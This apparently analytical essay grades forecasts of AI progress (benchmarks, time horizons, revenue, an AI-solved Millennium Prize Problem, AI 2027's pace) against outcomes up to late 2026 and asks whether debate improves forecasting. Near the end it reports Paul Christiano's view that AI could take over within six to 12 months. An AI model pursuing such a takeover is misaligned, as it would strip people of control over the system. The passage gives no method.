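Forecasters in the LEAP survey had an advantage over those in the tournament because they had seen more than two years of progress since ChatGPT, but they still underestimated how fast AI would improve. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and expected faster progress than most of its members on the two benchmarks at the top of the table, so his forecasts make the panel look more accurate than it was. The table combines figures from Todd and the Forecasting Research Institute.

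| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most panelists: 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
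| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5; public: 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |

The time horizon forecasts went out of date fastest. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, an increase of 1.18 doublings. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes. The record had risen by 1.05 doublings in under three weeks, nearly all the growth that experts had forecast for eight months.

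This was partly bad luck with timing, because progress on this measure comes in jumps when METR tests a new model. But the forecast also implied slow growth. It had 1.18 doublings over the 8.4 months to the end of December, or one about every seven months, the same as METR's trend since 2019. By then the AI Futures Project had switched to a faster trend, with a doubling time of four to four and a half months. Todd, who expected about six hours by the end of 2026, seemed on course in October.

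Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, then in the time an AI took to go from 2% to 4%, it will later go from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. This rule works only for low scores, because a score of 60% cannot double. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and found his later forecasts more accurate.

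### Thirty years early

The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey that asked when AI would solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI's models solved one of the Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, and AI had solved hundreds of other long-standing problems by October.

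Researchers who gave a median of 2054 could still have seen some chance of 2026. If they thought the chance was the same every year, a 50% chance over 30 years would imply a chance of about 4% by September 2026. This is close to the 5% that top forecasters gave in the summer of 2026, when the event was weeks or months away. A 4% event can happen without anyone having made a mistake, but the results on FrontierMath and the Olympiad went in the same direction.

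Todd did no better, giving a 7% chance by December 2027. He had expected a wide gap between difficult problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new insight. Many sceptics of near-term general AI expect the same gap, so its absence here is evidence against their view. That evidence is weaker for fields where people can't check answers as reliably as mathematical proofs.

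Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough when he made his forecast in July 2025. Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

### Who was least wrong

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, that AI experts did better but were still too slow, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests as a rule of thumb that whatever the leaders expected within six months took between six and 18 months. This is a generous standard, since a forecast can be wrong by a factor of three and still fit.

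Of his five formal forecasts, Todd counts three as within his stated range and two as much too slow. But he also chose which forecasts to compare, and the results support a view he had publicly argued in March 2025, that there was a significant chance of general AI by 2030.

The date of Todd's comparison also biases it towards finding underestimates. He published it in October 2026, when many of the forecasts were for the end of that year. A forecast for December is provably too slow as soon as AI passes the predicted score, but nobody can show that it was too fast until December is over. For example, Todd thinks his own forecast that leading AI companies would have $225 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high, but in October it was still unresolved.

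This can't explain the results for FrontierMath or LiveCodeBench Pro, where AI passed the forecasts a year before the deadline, but it does make the overall ranking less certain.

Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Todd also wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would carry on much as normal for a while. Because people who expect general AI soon and people who don't both made this prediction, the outcome doesn't favour either side. It does count against the expectation that record benchmark scores would quickly show up in national statistics.

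### Forecasts that were too fast

The website AI Digest ran a survey whose questions closed at the end of 2025, which avoids scoring the forecasts too early. It recruited 421 people, mainly through X and its newsletter. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they were among the most bullish forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

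| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, research engineering (human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
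| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Respondents expected faster progress on SWE-Bench Verified and a faster rise in public concern than occurred. Some expected job losses and worries about safety to make AI a leading political issue in 2025, which didn't happen. They underestimated revenue, partly because the survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many assumed revenue would double or triple, but it grew 4.8 times. Even tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, far below the outcome.

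Around the beginning of 2025, this self-selected crowd forecast a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of that year, which was almost exactly right. Most LEAP panelists, asked months later, forecast a lower score for the end of 2026. They underestimated progress despite their professional standing and the survey's careful design.

Company leaders made some of the best-known forecasts that came too early. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the small tracking website AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and marked four as missed. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by then. Five predictions chosen for their prominence can't be used to estimate a success rate. The verdicts also depend on wording.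 The site marks Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss, yet Anthropic's coding agent was already earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025.

### How far behind schedule is *AI 2027*?

*AI 2027* made enough numerical predictions for its makers to estimate how fast events were moving compared with the scenario. In August 2026, they estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, so something the scenario expected to take a year takes roughly 13 to 17 months.

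*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had first put the pace of progress at about 65% of what the scenario predicted. Progress on SWE-Bench Verified was among the slowest. The scenario expected scores to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Its annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. According to Todd, the scenario predicted that the largest AI company would have annual revenue of $38 billion by September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

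The figure for the pace depends heavily on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo got between 58% and 66% when they grouped similar predictions first. When they counted each prediction separately, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They preferred the grouped figure, which was less favorable to their scenario. But they graded their own work, and some of the grades rest on their own estimates, such as how much AI was speeding up research inside companies.

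That estimate later changed sharply. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the speed-up of AI research, the quantity that matters most to the scenario, well behind the scenario's forecast, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. Three months later, according to Lifland and colleagues, METR's assessment of Anthropic implied that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. In one quarter, the forecast went from one of the scenario's worst to one of its most cautious. However, METR itself would not have been surprised by an overall pace from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and its lower figure, which includes other companies' models, would shrink or remove the lead.

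The scenario's political forecasts have held up less well. In the scenario, China brings its AI companies and computing power together by mid-2026, but in reality the companies still compete with one another. The scenario's makers say their biggest numerical error was forecasting a rise in public attention to AI, because the survey they used to measure it showed none. The AI Digest respondents made the same mistake.

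Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds this pattern in Kokotajlo's earlier work too. In his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots that write notes to themselves while reasoning, AI assistants, and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024. He wrongly predicted a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps. Nardo argues that extending trends on a graph works for capabilities but not for politics, and that politics will increasingly decide what happens with AI. The November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 sets politics aside by assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

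### Did the arguing help?

No trial has compared forecasters who argue with opponents to a control group on questions about AI. The track records can't show whether argument improves forecasts, because the exercises involved different people, questions and years. The tournament did badly on AI after months of organised argument. The AI Digest survey did fairly well without any, but its respondents had seen ChatGPT and were forecasting only a year ahead.

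The improvement in the tournament's data came from pooling forecasts, which works even without discussion. Karger and colleagues found that the discussions barely changed people's forecasts, so they can't have made them much more accurate. Comparing each participant's early and late forecasts wouldn't show whether discussion helped, because people also had months to read and think by themselves.

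A proper test of these methods would cost little by the standards of these projects. Organisers could randomly assign forecasters to work alone, read the other side's best case, or argue with an opponent, all for the same number of hours, and then score them on questions that resolve within a year. The questions would have to cover more than benchmarks. Otherwise, the group that happened to be more bullish could win just because progress was faster than expected.

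Valid criticism can also make a forecast less accurate in the short run. titotal and Peter Johnson found real bugs in the *AI 2027* model, and fixing them moved its date more than two years later. Evidence since then has moved the group's own forecast back to 2027. Even if the early date proves right, fixing the bugs would still have been correct.

New measurements seem to have changed more minds than debates have. Mowshowitz describes many people reconsidering their dates after METR's November report, including Paul Christiano, who had once given only an 8% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025. Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months and wants a pause. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, an article for the defence news site Defense One, brought the change to a wider audience, claiming that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. That claim has no probability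 attached, so it could not be proved wrong even if superintelligence had not arrived by the end of 2027.

### From benchmarks to general AI

The evidence so far doesn't support using people's accuracy on benchmark forecasts to decide whose forecasts of general AI to trust. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others, but the two groups scored about equally well. Those with later dates did slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-run risks.

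Forecasters who agree about benchmark scores can still disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Erdil. Much of the difference between their dates comes from how far each treats benchmarks as a measure of progress towards general AI. RE-Bench sets tidy problems with quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once, so an AI can beat the human baseline on the benchmark without being able to do that research.

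The same ambiguity affects whether LEAP's experts should change their median date of 2050. If an expert's date depends only on the pace of progress, and time horizons double every four months instead of the seven that the panel's forecast implied, progress would be 1.75 times as fast as expected. The 24 years from 2026 to 2050 would shrink to about 14, which gives 2040. An expert whose date depends on an obstacle that benchmarks don't measure, such as learning on the job over several months, would have no reason to change it. Asking experts which of these their dates depend on would make their next forecasts much more informative.

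Revenue is stronger evidence of usefulness than a test score, because customers pay for what they find useful. Even the bullish AI Digest respondents underestimated AI revenue by nearly half, so the view that AI is becoming more impressive but not more useful looks weak. But revenue can grow very fast even if AI does only a few kinds of work well, and coding probably accounts for a large part of it.

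A more direct test will come in 2030, when the tournament resolves its question of whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that general AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, domain experts 9%, and experts of all kinds 3%. If he does affirm it, the domain experts will gain about 3.2 bits of credit over the superforecasters, by the measure Christiano used for his Olympiad bet. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will gain only 0.12 bits, too little to show that they understood the question better.
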